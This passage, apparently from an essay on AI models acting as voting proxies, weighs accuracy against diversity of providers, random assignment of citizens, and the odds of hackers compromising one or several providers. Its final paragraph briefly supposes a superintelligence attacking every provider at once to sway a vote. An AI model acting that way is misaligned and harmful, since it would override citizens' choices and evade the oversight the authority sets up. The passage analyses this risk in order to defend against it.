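Most citizens would reasonably want the most accurate proxy, so without a rule the market would tend to concentrate on one or two. A cap would force some citizens to use a weaker one. Accuracy can be worth more than variety. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms chose the best applicants when they used each company's latest model, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly picked models. But *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a varied group of models with lower average accuracy gets the right answer. It also proves that picking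 the most accurate models would always be best if errors were independent.

In the power grid vote, somewhat weaker proxies would do little harm if they were weaker for everyone. Raising the ordinary error rate from 5 to 10 percent lowers the tilt needed to reverse the result from about 3.5 points to 3.1. A gap in accuracy between the two sides is more dangerous because it works like a tilt. It could easily arise if one side were poorer, older or more rural and ended up with the cheaper providers.

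Assigning citizens to providers at random would prevent this, because each provider would then serve about the same mix of supporters and opponents. It would also take away people's right to leave a provider they distrust. A compromise is to let them leave but assign their new provider at random too. Some citizens would still have worse proxies than their neighbours, so the authority should set a minimum accuracy and randomly reassign everyone every year or two.

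Sixteen providers also give attackers sixteen targets. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of being hacked each year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 56 percent. That is still better than a monopoly with a 5 percent chance, because one hacked provider could reverse only very close votes. An attacker who controlled six providers would need about 9 extra points of error from each. The chance of six or more independent break-ins in a year is about 1 in 12,000.

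Those break-ins would not be independent if the providers rented computers from the same company or used the same software to load their models. A single flaw in that software could let an attacker into all sixteen at once, and the smaller providers would probably be the slowest to fix it. A superintelligence that wanted to influence the vote could also attack every provider at the same time, so the authority would need to limit shared suppliers as well as shared models.
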